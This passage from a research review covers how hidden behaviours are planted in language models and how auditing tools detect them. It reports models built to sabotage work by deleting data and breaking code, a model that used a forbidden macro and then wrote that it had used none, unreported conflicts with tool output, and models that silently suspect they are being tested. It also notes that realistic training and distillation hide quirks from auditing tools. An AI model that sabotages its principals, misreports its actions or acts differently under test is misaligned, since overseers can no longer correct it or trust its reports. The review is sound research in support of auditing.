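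Flattery would be a good subject for a proper comparison of planted and naturally arising behaviours, because *AuditBench* includes models with planted flattery and chat models also pick it up in ordinary training. Running the same auditing tools on both kinds of model, with the same prompts and judge, would give a first estimate of how much easier the planted version is to find.

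## How much does a score depend on how the behaviour was planted?

A quirk can be easy or nearly impossible to find depending on how researchers planted it, even among models that show it equally often. In one group of five models that mentioned submarines at similar rates, the strongest signal from a white-box tool was 20 times as strong as the weakest.

Success rates on *AuditBench* also varied with the training recipe. But Sheshadri and colleagues did not equalise how often their models showed the planted behaviours, so some recipes may simply have produced stronger quirks. A fair comparison of recipes has to hold that strength constant.

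### Seven ways to plant one quirk

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, made this comparison with three harmless quirks: believing eight false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian dishes when discussing food, and bringing up submarines when discussing military matters. They planted each quirk in two small language models, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B.

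Three of their methods fine-tune a finished model. The first two, also used in *AuditBench*, train it on demonstrations of the quirk or on synthetic documents about it. The third, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses preference pairs, which are two answers to the same prompt, and trains the model to favour the answer with the quirk. Developers also use DPO in ordinary chat training.

The team used each method with and without an equal amount of unrelated data, which gives six ways of planting a behaviour. The seventh, integrated training, starts from an earlier version of the model and repeats the developer's DPO stage with a few changes to the data. OLMo suits this because its developers published all their training data. The team altered or added fewer than 2.5% of the 378,301 preference pairs. For the Italian quirk, a language model rewrote preferred answers about food to recommend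 Italian dishes. Gemma's training data is not public, so the team added OLMo's preference stage to the finished Gemma model, which imitates ordinary training less closely.

Three quirks, seven methods and two base models give 42 combinations. Repeats with reordered or regenerated data brought the total to 61 models.

### Matching the expression rates

The quirk expression rate is the share of responses to relevant prompts in which the quirk appears. If a tool finds a quirk that appears in 80% of responses and misses one that appears in 10%, the difference in expression rate may explain the result, rather than the planting method. Szablewski and colleagues therefore adjusted the learning rate and the amount of training data until the versions of each quirk had similar expression rates. On 435 test prompts, nearly all versions were within 6 percentage points of the integrated version. The OLMo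 cake models trained on documents showed the quirk slightly less often, in 23–24% of responses compared with 31% for the integrated version.

Six points is a loose match for a weak quirk. The OLMo versions of the Italian quirk had rates between 9.2% and 14.5%. The original model already favoured Italian food in 3.0% of responses, so the strongest version had gained almost twice as much of the quirk as the weakest. The submarine quirk is a better test because its rates ranged from 75% to 81% across the five OLMo versions in the main comparison.

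The team also checked that the quirks rarely appeared in unrelated conversations and that a language model could not guess them from ordinary answers. The OLMo submarine models trained on documents failed the second check, so the team excluded all document-trained submarine models from the main results.

### Equal expression, unequal scores

The team then used four white-box tools: activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens. The Jacobian lens is a version of the logit lens that corrects for how representations change between layers. In the main tests, the team applied each tool to the difference between the quirky model's activations and those of a reference model without the quirk.

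For the activation oracle, the team ran both models on 20 prompts unrelated to the quirk and had the oracle describe the differences. A language model that had not been told the quirk then tried to identify it from these descriptions. Its accuracy averaged 41.1% over the trained models but 10.8% for those with integrated training. The integrated version had the lowest or second-lowest score in almost every comparison using activation oracles or steering. The main exception was the logit lens, which did relatively well on the integrated version of the Italian quirk.

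No other method was consistently easy or hard to read. The ranking of methods changed with the quirk, the tool and sometimes the base model. The submarine quirk also became harder to read when the team replaced the data it had adapted from existing datasets with fully synthetic data, though the quirk's expression rate stayed about the same.

The order of the training data made little difference. The team trained each OLMo cake model on three orderings, and the scores varied much less between orderings than between methods, so the differences between methods are unlikely to be random noise. However, the cake quirk was hard to read in most versions, which left its scores little room to vary.

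### Learning a quirk from another model

The team also made 96 models by distillation. In distillation, a student model without the quirk trains on answers written by a teacher model that has it. Each student was built on a different base model from its teacher's. A student that shares its teacher's base model can pick up the teacher's traits even from unrelated text.

The students' expression rates were close to their teachers', but activation oracles did much worse on them:

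| Models | Activation oracle accuracy |
|---|---|
| All trained models | 41.1% |
| Integrated training only | 10.8% |
| All students of trained teachers | 16.3% |
| Students of teachers trained on demonstrations | 28.9% |
| Students of teachers trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Students of teachers fine-tuned on preference pairs | 6.0% |
| Students of teachers with integrated training | 4.8% |

Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the original training data has an unnatural style that tools can detect. A student trains only on its teacher's answers, which are in the teacher's usual style.

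Another group of students were distilled from teachers that had no special training and showed the quirk only because they were prompted to. Activation oracles did better on these students than on the others, so distillation does not always hide a quirk. But the comparison is unclear because some of these students also showed the quirk in unrelated conversations or revealed it in ordinary answers.

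### Is a less damaged model harder to read?

Integrated training and distillation imitate a more natural way of acquiring a behaviour, and both often make it harder to detect. In *How to train your model organism*, a team at Northeastern University studied a different aspect of realism, which is how much of the original model remains after a behaviour is planted.

The team tests that the model shows the behaviour when it should and not otherwise, that it keeps its general knowledge and its ability to hold a conversation, and that its outputs look natural. For naturalness, they check whether a judge can tell the model's worked maths solutions from the original model's, and whether the difference in activations contains words about the planted behaviour.

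The team retrained 80 of the *Pando* models, whose hidden rules decide whether to buy a car. The originals learned their rules from example answers, and the new versions learned the same rules from preference pairs. All the new versions followed their rules at least 95% of the time. The average conversation score rose from 86% to about 94% of the base model's. The judge's accuracy at spotting the retrained models' solutions fell from 77% to about 55%, close to guessing.

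When the team reran the auditing tools, the logit lens improved most on the models that had recovered the most ability. Changes in the four measures of ability and naturalness explained 25% of the variation in its accuracy change, beyond what the depth of the decision tree explained. One model's rule depended mainly on the car's brand. When that model rejected a BMW, "BMW" now ranked 8th on average among the logit lens's top words, up from 23rd. Accuracy at predicting the model's decisions rose from 56% to 76%. Circuit tracing was the only other tool to show a statistically significant link, and that link could disappear when the team left out a single model.

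Comparing changes within pairs of models avoids confounding by the simplicity of the planted rule. Simple rules are easier to guess, and learning one does less damage to a model's general ability. Among the original *Pando* models, those with more general ability therefore seemed easier to audit. This was true even for the baseline, which sees only ten of a model's decisions and so cannot benefit from the model's general knowledge. Once the team controlled for the simplicity of the rules, no significant correlation remained.

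The study's strongest correlation between a measure of ability or naturalness and a tool's success comes from 19 of the OLMo models that Szablewski and colleagues built. Among models with the same quirk, general knowledge had a correlation of +0.76 with how clearly the logit lens revealed the quirk when it was used without a reference model. This seems to contradict the finding that realistic training hides a quirk, but the correlation was only +0.16 with a reference model, and for activation oracles it was slightly negative in both settings.

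The five OLMo submarine models show the difference. The two middle columns give the total probability that the logit lens assigned to words related to the quirk.

| Planting method | Logit lens with a reference model | Logit lens alone | General knowledge, relative to the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated training | 3.4% | 0.087% | 1.000 |
| Preference pairs, mixed with other data | 9.5% | 0.069% | 0.995 |
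| Preference pairs only | 20.8% | 0.070% | 0.996 |
| Demonstrations, mixed with other data | 16.2% | 0.016% | 0.921 |
| Demonstrations only | 68.7% | 0.016% | 0.978 |

The integrated model is the least damaged of the five. It is the hardest to read with a reference model and the easiest to read without one, so the two findings do not conflict.

These results do not deserve equal weight. Szablewski and colleagues estimated how high a score chance could produce by having the judge for one quirk score models with a different quirk. The logit lens alone never scored above that level in the middle layer, the source of its strongest submarine signals. The supposed submarine words in the integrated model included "ships" and "Mines", but the most common was "/sub", which could just as well be part of a file path. Scoring the original model, which has no planted quirk, would be a useful control.

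The correlation also mostly reflects a difference between two groups. Models trained on preference pairs had better general knowledge and higher logit-lens scores than models trained on demonstrations or documents. Something else about preference training could explain both differences.

The Northeastern team's own models, which have planted biases about patients' race, gender or age, show no consistent pattern either. For the race bias, the Jacobian lens revealed more in models that had kept more of their medical knowledge (correlation +0.49). For the gender and age biases, it revealed less in models that had kept more of their conversational ability (correlations −0.40 and −0.49). Researchers therefore cannot correct for damage by assuming that damaged models are always easier, or always harder, to audit.

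### Averaging the weights

The Northeastern team's remedy for damage is to move the fine-tuned model part of the way back to the original. If W₀ is the original model's weights and W₁ the fine-tuned model's, the new weights are

W = (1 − q)W₀ + qW₁

Multiplying the weight changes from fine-tuning by a factor q requires no further training. If fine-tuning raised a weight from 0.50 to 0.60, a q of 0.8 gives 0.58. Lowering q from 1, which leaves the model unchanged, to 0 removes the quirk. This scaling can work because the quirk and the damage from fine-tuning need not fade at the same rate as q falls.

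In one model that recommends aggressive treatment for young patients, the bias appeared in 72% of relevant cases before averaging and just as often with q at 0.8. The rate fell below the team's 60% minimum only when q was 0.6 or less. Over the range of q the team tried, medical accuracy recovered from 82% to 97% of the original model's.

The average gains were small, partly because preference training had done little damage. On a combined scale where 1 means indistinguishable from the original, averaging raised the scores from 0.958 to 0.970 for the age bias, from 0.982 to 0.987 for race and from 0.980 to 0.983 for gender. Many averaged models also lost too much of the bias. Only 58 of 315 met the team's standard for a successfully planted behaviour, compared with 34 of 72 models trained on preference pairs without averaging or added chat data.

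Averaging may also do little to remove traces from the activations. When the weight changes are small, it should shrink the difference between the two models without changing its direction much, so a tool that amplifies the difference might still read it. The medical models were unsuitable for testing this because they had almost no readable traces even before averaging.

### Should researchers mix in unrelated data?

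Minder and colleagues advise mixing unrelated data into the training data because this weakened the traces of narrow training in their experiments, even at one unrelated example for every ten about the quirk. Szablewski and colleagues used equal amounts of the two and found no consistent effect. In eight comparisons on OLMo models, mixing substantially lowered the accuracy of activation oracles in two, raised it in two and left it about the same in four.

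Matching the expression rates may explain part of the disagreement. Unrelated data dilutes the quirk, so a mixed model may need more training to express it equally often. When the OLMo cake model was trained on preference pairs, the mixed version used about 6,750 pairs about cakes and the unmixed version used 2,688. The extra training could restore some of the traces that mixing removes. The experiment was also flawed because about 36% of the main dataset used for mixing consisted of duplicates, which the team discovered afterwards.

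The Northeastern team objects to chat data because it changes how a model writes. In all six comparisons on the medical models, it made the worked maths solutions easier to tell from the original model's. After training on chat data full of formatted lists, the models used bullet points in 11.1% of their solutions, up from 1.5% in the original model. A second chat dataset instead made the solutions terser.

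The three teams measured different things, so their advice conflicts less than it seems to. Mixing in unrelated data can be worth trying when the unmixed model has readable traces, as many models trained on synthetic documents do, but it may not remove them. The Northeastern team found that about a quarter of the words decoded from the cake models trained on documents were related to the quirk, with or without mixing. When there are no traces to remove, as in the medical models, mixing has a downside and no clear benefit. Answers written by the original model might be a better source of unrelated data than someone else's chat dataset, since they would not teach the model a new style.

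### What better test models would cost

Both teams want benchmark developers to stop relying on one training recipe. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each tool on several quirks, recipes and base models, and treating a result on any single model as uninformative. They also want developers to match and report expression rates. This multiplies the work, because each recipe needs its own search for a learning rate and a stopping point.

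Integrated training takes the most compute. Each run took about four hours on four H100 chips, or 16 chip-hours, while an ordinary fine-tuning run took about half an hour on one older A100. Integrated training also requires the developer's training data, which is rarely public. Distillation from a teacher trained on preference pairs takes much less compute and produced models that were at least as hard to read, but it adds a second round of training and requires generating the teacher's answers.

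The Northeastern team recommends training on preference pairs rather than demonstrations, averaging the weights, and checking ability and naturalness against the original model. Preference training needs careful tuning. With the standard method, the age bias appeared in an average of only 17% of relevant cases, and 43% of responses contained no usable answer. Adding a loss term that directly rewards the preferred answer raised the bias rate to 63% and almost eliminated the unusable responses. The team also warns, as Arcadia Alignment did, that developers could train models to do well on these checks without making the models more realistic.

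No one has tested either set of recommendations on a large model with a hidden objective. The models had 1 to 8 billion parameters, and the integrated versions changed only one late stage of training. Szablewski and colleagues expect quirks planted in earlier stages to be harder to find, but planting one during pretraining would take far more compute than anything they tried.

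## What does a pass or a fail on planted ground truth prove?

A pass on a planted test shows that a tool can find one planted thing, but auditors want to conclude that it will also find things nobody planted. How well a pass supports that conclusion depends mostly on how often a tool that is useless outside the test would pass anyway.

### A worked example

Suppose an auditor thinks a new tool has a 30% chance of working on behaviours that nobody planted. Suppose also that a tool that works on those behaviours passes the planted test 90% of the time, and one that doesn't still passes 60% of the time, perhaps because it picks up traces of the fine-tuning instead of the behaviour.

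Out of 1,000 such tools, 300 would work on natural cases, and 270 of those would pass. Of the 700 useless tools, 420 would pass. So 270 of the 690 passing tools work, or 39%. This is Bayes' rule, which in symbols is

P(works | pass) = (0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.39

Among the 310 tools that fail, 30 work, so a fail lowers the estimate to 0.10. The table repeats the calculation for two other invented tests, starting from 0.3 each time.

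| Test | Working tools that pass | Useless tools that pass | Estimate after a pass | Estimate after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 60% | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| Selective | 90% | 10% | 0.79 | 0.05 |
| Harder than natural cases | 40% | 2% | 0.90 | 0.21 |

A pass on the easy test multiplies the odds that the tool works by 90 ÷ 60, or 1.5. A pass on the selective test multiplies them by 9. Passing five or six easy tests would raise the odds about as much as passing one selective test, but only if the easy tests were independent, and they may not be. If every benchmark plants its behaviours with synthetic documents, a tool that only detects synthetic documents will pass them all, and a second pass adds almost no evidence that the tool works.

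Nobody knows how often useless tools pass the existing benchmarks. A control could give some idea. For example, researchers could train a model on documents about a behaviour, check that the model does not show it, and see whether a tool reports the behaviour anyway.

### Planted tests as a minimum bar

Some benchmark developers claim only that their tests set a minimum bar, including Lindner and colleagues for compiled networks and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso for sparse autoencoders. The easy test in the table fits this view. A tool that works on natural cases should also work on a simplified one, so failing counts heavily against it, though passing may show little.

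Treutlein and colleagues applied the same reasoning to a whole audit. Their three saboteurs were versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that deleted data, broke code or gave unhelpful answers when working on Anthropic's own projects. An automated agent ran a light version of Anthropic's usual pre-release audit, and a researcher had two hours to review the results. The researcher put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for both benign models.

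The team infers that the audit would catch a current Claude model that was openly trying to sabotage Anthropic. The result supports this narrow claim reasonably well for a test with only five models. The claim does not extend to a model whose sabotage looks like honest mistakes, which the team expects to be much harder to catch, or to one that behaves well whenever it suspects a test, which the team lists as a problem for future work.

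### Planted models as a worst case

Other researchers build planted models that are meant to be harder than anything they will meet in practice. Francis Rhys Ward's *Three types of model organism* separates these from two other kinds:

- Worst-case models make the job of a safety technique as hard as possible. Password-locked models and sleeper agents are examples, and Ward puts *AuditBench* here too.
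- Natural models come from a realistic training process with some change, such as rewarding a model when its written reasoning looks good to a monitor. They show how a failure could arise.
- Constructed models have a feared property because somebody trained for it directly, in a way that no developer would. One example is a model trained on a specification that tells it to scheme. Researchers hope to learn from them how a real model with that property would behave.

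A worst-case model corresponds to the last row of the table. If the planted case is harder than natural cases, a tool that cannot handle natural cases will almost never pass, so a pass is strong evidence. A fail is much weaker evidence, because a good tool may fail too. This reverses the minimum-bar argument, and the two arguments cannot both apply to the same natural case. Anyone who reads a result on *AuditBench* has to decide whether the benchmark is easier or harder than the natural case.

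One commenter on Ward's post objected that the extra difficulty of the planted case is only a hope, and that relying on it is a bad habit in security work. The commenter also argued that a model organism can show that a failure exists but can never prove that none does. The reply was that the aim of worst-case work is to have good reasons to believe the planted case is harder, rather than to take it on trust.

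Good reasons are hard to find, because a model can be harder to audit in one way and easier in another. *AuditBench* trained its models not to confess, which should make questioning harder than it is for many natural behaviours. But some of those models repeat their training documents unprompted, which makes them easier to audit. *On model organisms*, a blog post giving the personal opinion of a member of Arcadia Impact's alignment team, compares these models and the sleeper agents to mice bred to develop a human disease. The mice may show the right symptoms without having the same illness. Mouse cancers, for instance, typically appear in young, healthy animals, whereas many human patients are old and have weak immune systems. According to the post, the planted models are not very representative of a model that became deceptive on its own.

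The censored Chinese models allow a partial check on whether success on planted secrets carries over. Casademunt and colleagues found that prefilling, which had worked on planted secrets, also drew more true facts out of the censored models. Having the model write the user's next message had worked on planted secrets too, but it did not carry over. The larger of their two main models usually completed the user's message and then gave a censored answer, while the smaller one tended to stop after a few words. Passing on planted secrets was therefore some evidence that a technique would transfer, but it did not show which of the two would.

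Two techniques did well on these two models: showing the model examples of truthful answers, and having it continue plain text. Both also worked on three far larger censored models, including DeepSeek-R1. This suggests that results from tests on natural behaviour may carry over to other models, although all five models share the same kind of censorship.

Probably the best argument for planting behaviours is that today's natural problems may be a poor guide to future ones. A contributor to *I support the “focus on downstream tasks” pivot*, an online discussion of how to choose test problems, expects future models to be expensive to evaluate, aware of their situation and possibly scheming. Prefilling, for example, may work now only because models do not check for it. Researchers could plant that check in a model today and see whether prefilling still works, even though the model would be unrealistic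 by current standards.

The other main participant accepted planted models for narrow questions like this one but doubted that discoveries made by exploring them freely would generalise. That distinction seems right. A planted model can test whether a tool works despite one specific difficulty, which the model's developers know because they added it.

### Certainty or realism

A developer of *InterpBench* has proposed using planted networks, whose answers are known, as a general check on interpretability. The developer was replying to an argument that most of machine learning has public benchmarks that eliminate bad ideas, while interpretability has none, so its researchers have to guard against every way of fooling themselves. With planted networks, the developer argued, researchers would only have to make the test network realistic enough.

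The reply welcomed such benchmarks but said they don't solve every problem. Researchers who train a network realistically don't know which algorithm it learned, and if they force a known algorithm on it, the network may not be realistic. Gupta and colleagues had tried to reduce this tradeoff by making their networks resemble ordinary ones. But the reply argued that researchers still cannot simply raise a score on *InterpBench* and trust it as they would a score on a general knowledge test.

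In the worked example, realism matters because it lowers the share of useless tools that pass. But researchers can't measure that share without knowing which tools are useless on natural networks, and they built the benchmark because they couldn't find that out directly.

### When a fail misleads

A fail counts against a tool only if a working tool would probably have passed. Damage from planting can break this condition, since it seems to make some tools perform worse. Suppose damage to the test model cuts the pass rate of working tools on the selective test from 90% to 50%. A fail then lowers the estimated probability that the tool works to 0.19. An auditor who ignored the damage would lower it to 0.05 and give up on the tool too readily.

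Something similar happened in the sabotage audit, where the automated agent surfaced only one of the three saboteurs without the researcher's help. The agent nearly always noted the sabotage in its summaries of single conversations, but it left the evidence out of its overall reports on the other two models. Those models' average scores did not stand out either, because all five test models, including the benign ones, misbehaved in scattered ways far more often than the released Sonnet 4.5.

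Treutlein and colleagues point out that the agent would have succeeded alone if the benign models had behaved as well as Sonnet 4.5. This only partly excuses the agent, because some of the saboteurs' high scores presumably came from the same scattered misbehaviour, and a real saboteur might behave as well as Sonnet 4.5 apart from its sabotage. The team left the harder test of detecting such a saboteur to future work. The evidence missing from the overall reports is also the agent's fault, however the models behaved.

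### From planted models to released ones

Auditors can often confirm what a tool found in a released model, but they cannot count what it missed. They can count misses in planted tests, so the two kinds of evidence complement each other.

In 2025, Anthropic tested an agent that holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, though a person had to review the many transcripts it produced. In the audit of Claude Opus 4, the same agent found what Anthropic calls a "spiritual bliss" state, which two copies of the model very often begin to express when they talk to each other for long enough. This finding is easy to confirm because the behaviour is visible in the conversations and anyone with access can rerun them.

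Claims about a model's unspoken thoughts are much harder to confirm. The main example is the natural language autoencoder, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). One copy of a language model turns an activation into a written description, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards accurate rebuilding but doesn't check whether the description is true.

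The planted test used a Claude Haiku 3.5 version of the model that exploits reward models. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with the new tool found the model's objective in 12–15% of runs without seeing the training data. Agents without it succeeded in less than 3% of runs, even with other interpretability tools.

Two of the team's choices may have helped. First, the team read activations from a layer where earlier work had found a representation of reward-model bias. An auditor facing an unfamiliar model would not know to choose that layer. When the team read a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, the descriptions mentioned individual habits but not reward models. The autoencoder that the paper evaluates on Claude Opus 4.6 reads a layer at the same relative depth. Second, the team changed the grading rule to credit evidence from the model's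 internals, although it checked the new rule against hand-graded reports.

Anthropic used the tool in its pre-release audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. The findings differ in how well other evidence supports them.

The best-supported one concerns early versions of Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation, the tool's descriptions referred to Russian well before the reply began, even before the user mentioned vodka. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" did not stop the model from answering in Russian. The researchers guessed from the descriptions that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language. They later confirmed this outside the model, by finding such examples in the training data.

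A second method supports another finding. Researchers told Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool they had rigged to return 492. The model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that. Attribution graphs, which use gradients to estimate how internal features affect an output, also showed an early "ends with 91" feature outweighing the tool's result. The graphs support this account of the calculation, but they don't settle how to interpret the descriptions' references to deception, which appeared only as the model gave its answer. The researchers took these references as signs that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it planned to deceive.

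In training, Mythos Preview used a macro after being told not to, then added a line to its script saying it had used none. The descriptions of its activations referred to misleading a grader. The supporting experiment used a different model, Opus 4.6, in an artificial set-up where the prompt hinted that even numbers earn a reward but the user asked for an odd one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, converted that edit into a change in activations and applied it to the model. Opus 4.6 then gave odd numbers more often than after a random change. So the descriptions captured something that influenced its choice, but the experiment was sensitive to small details and did not reproduce through Anthropic's public interface.

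The last finding, that Opus 4.6 often suspects a test without saying so, has no known answer to check against. The descriptions showed this suspicion on 26% of problems in one coding benchmark and in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked whether the measure moved in the expected direction. It rose when they steered the model towards believing it was being tested and fell when they steered it the other way. When they rewrote the prompts of eleven tests to be more realistic, the measure fell or stayed the same on all of them, though some of the changes were within the noise.

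These checks support using the measure to compare tests, but they don't support treating 26% as the true rate. In a test that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, the measure was lower than the rate at which the model openly said it suspected it was being tested. The researchers had sampled only 50 tokens from each long response, and even the descriptions of tokens next to the model's open statements did not mention the suspicion.
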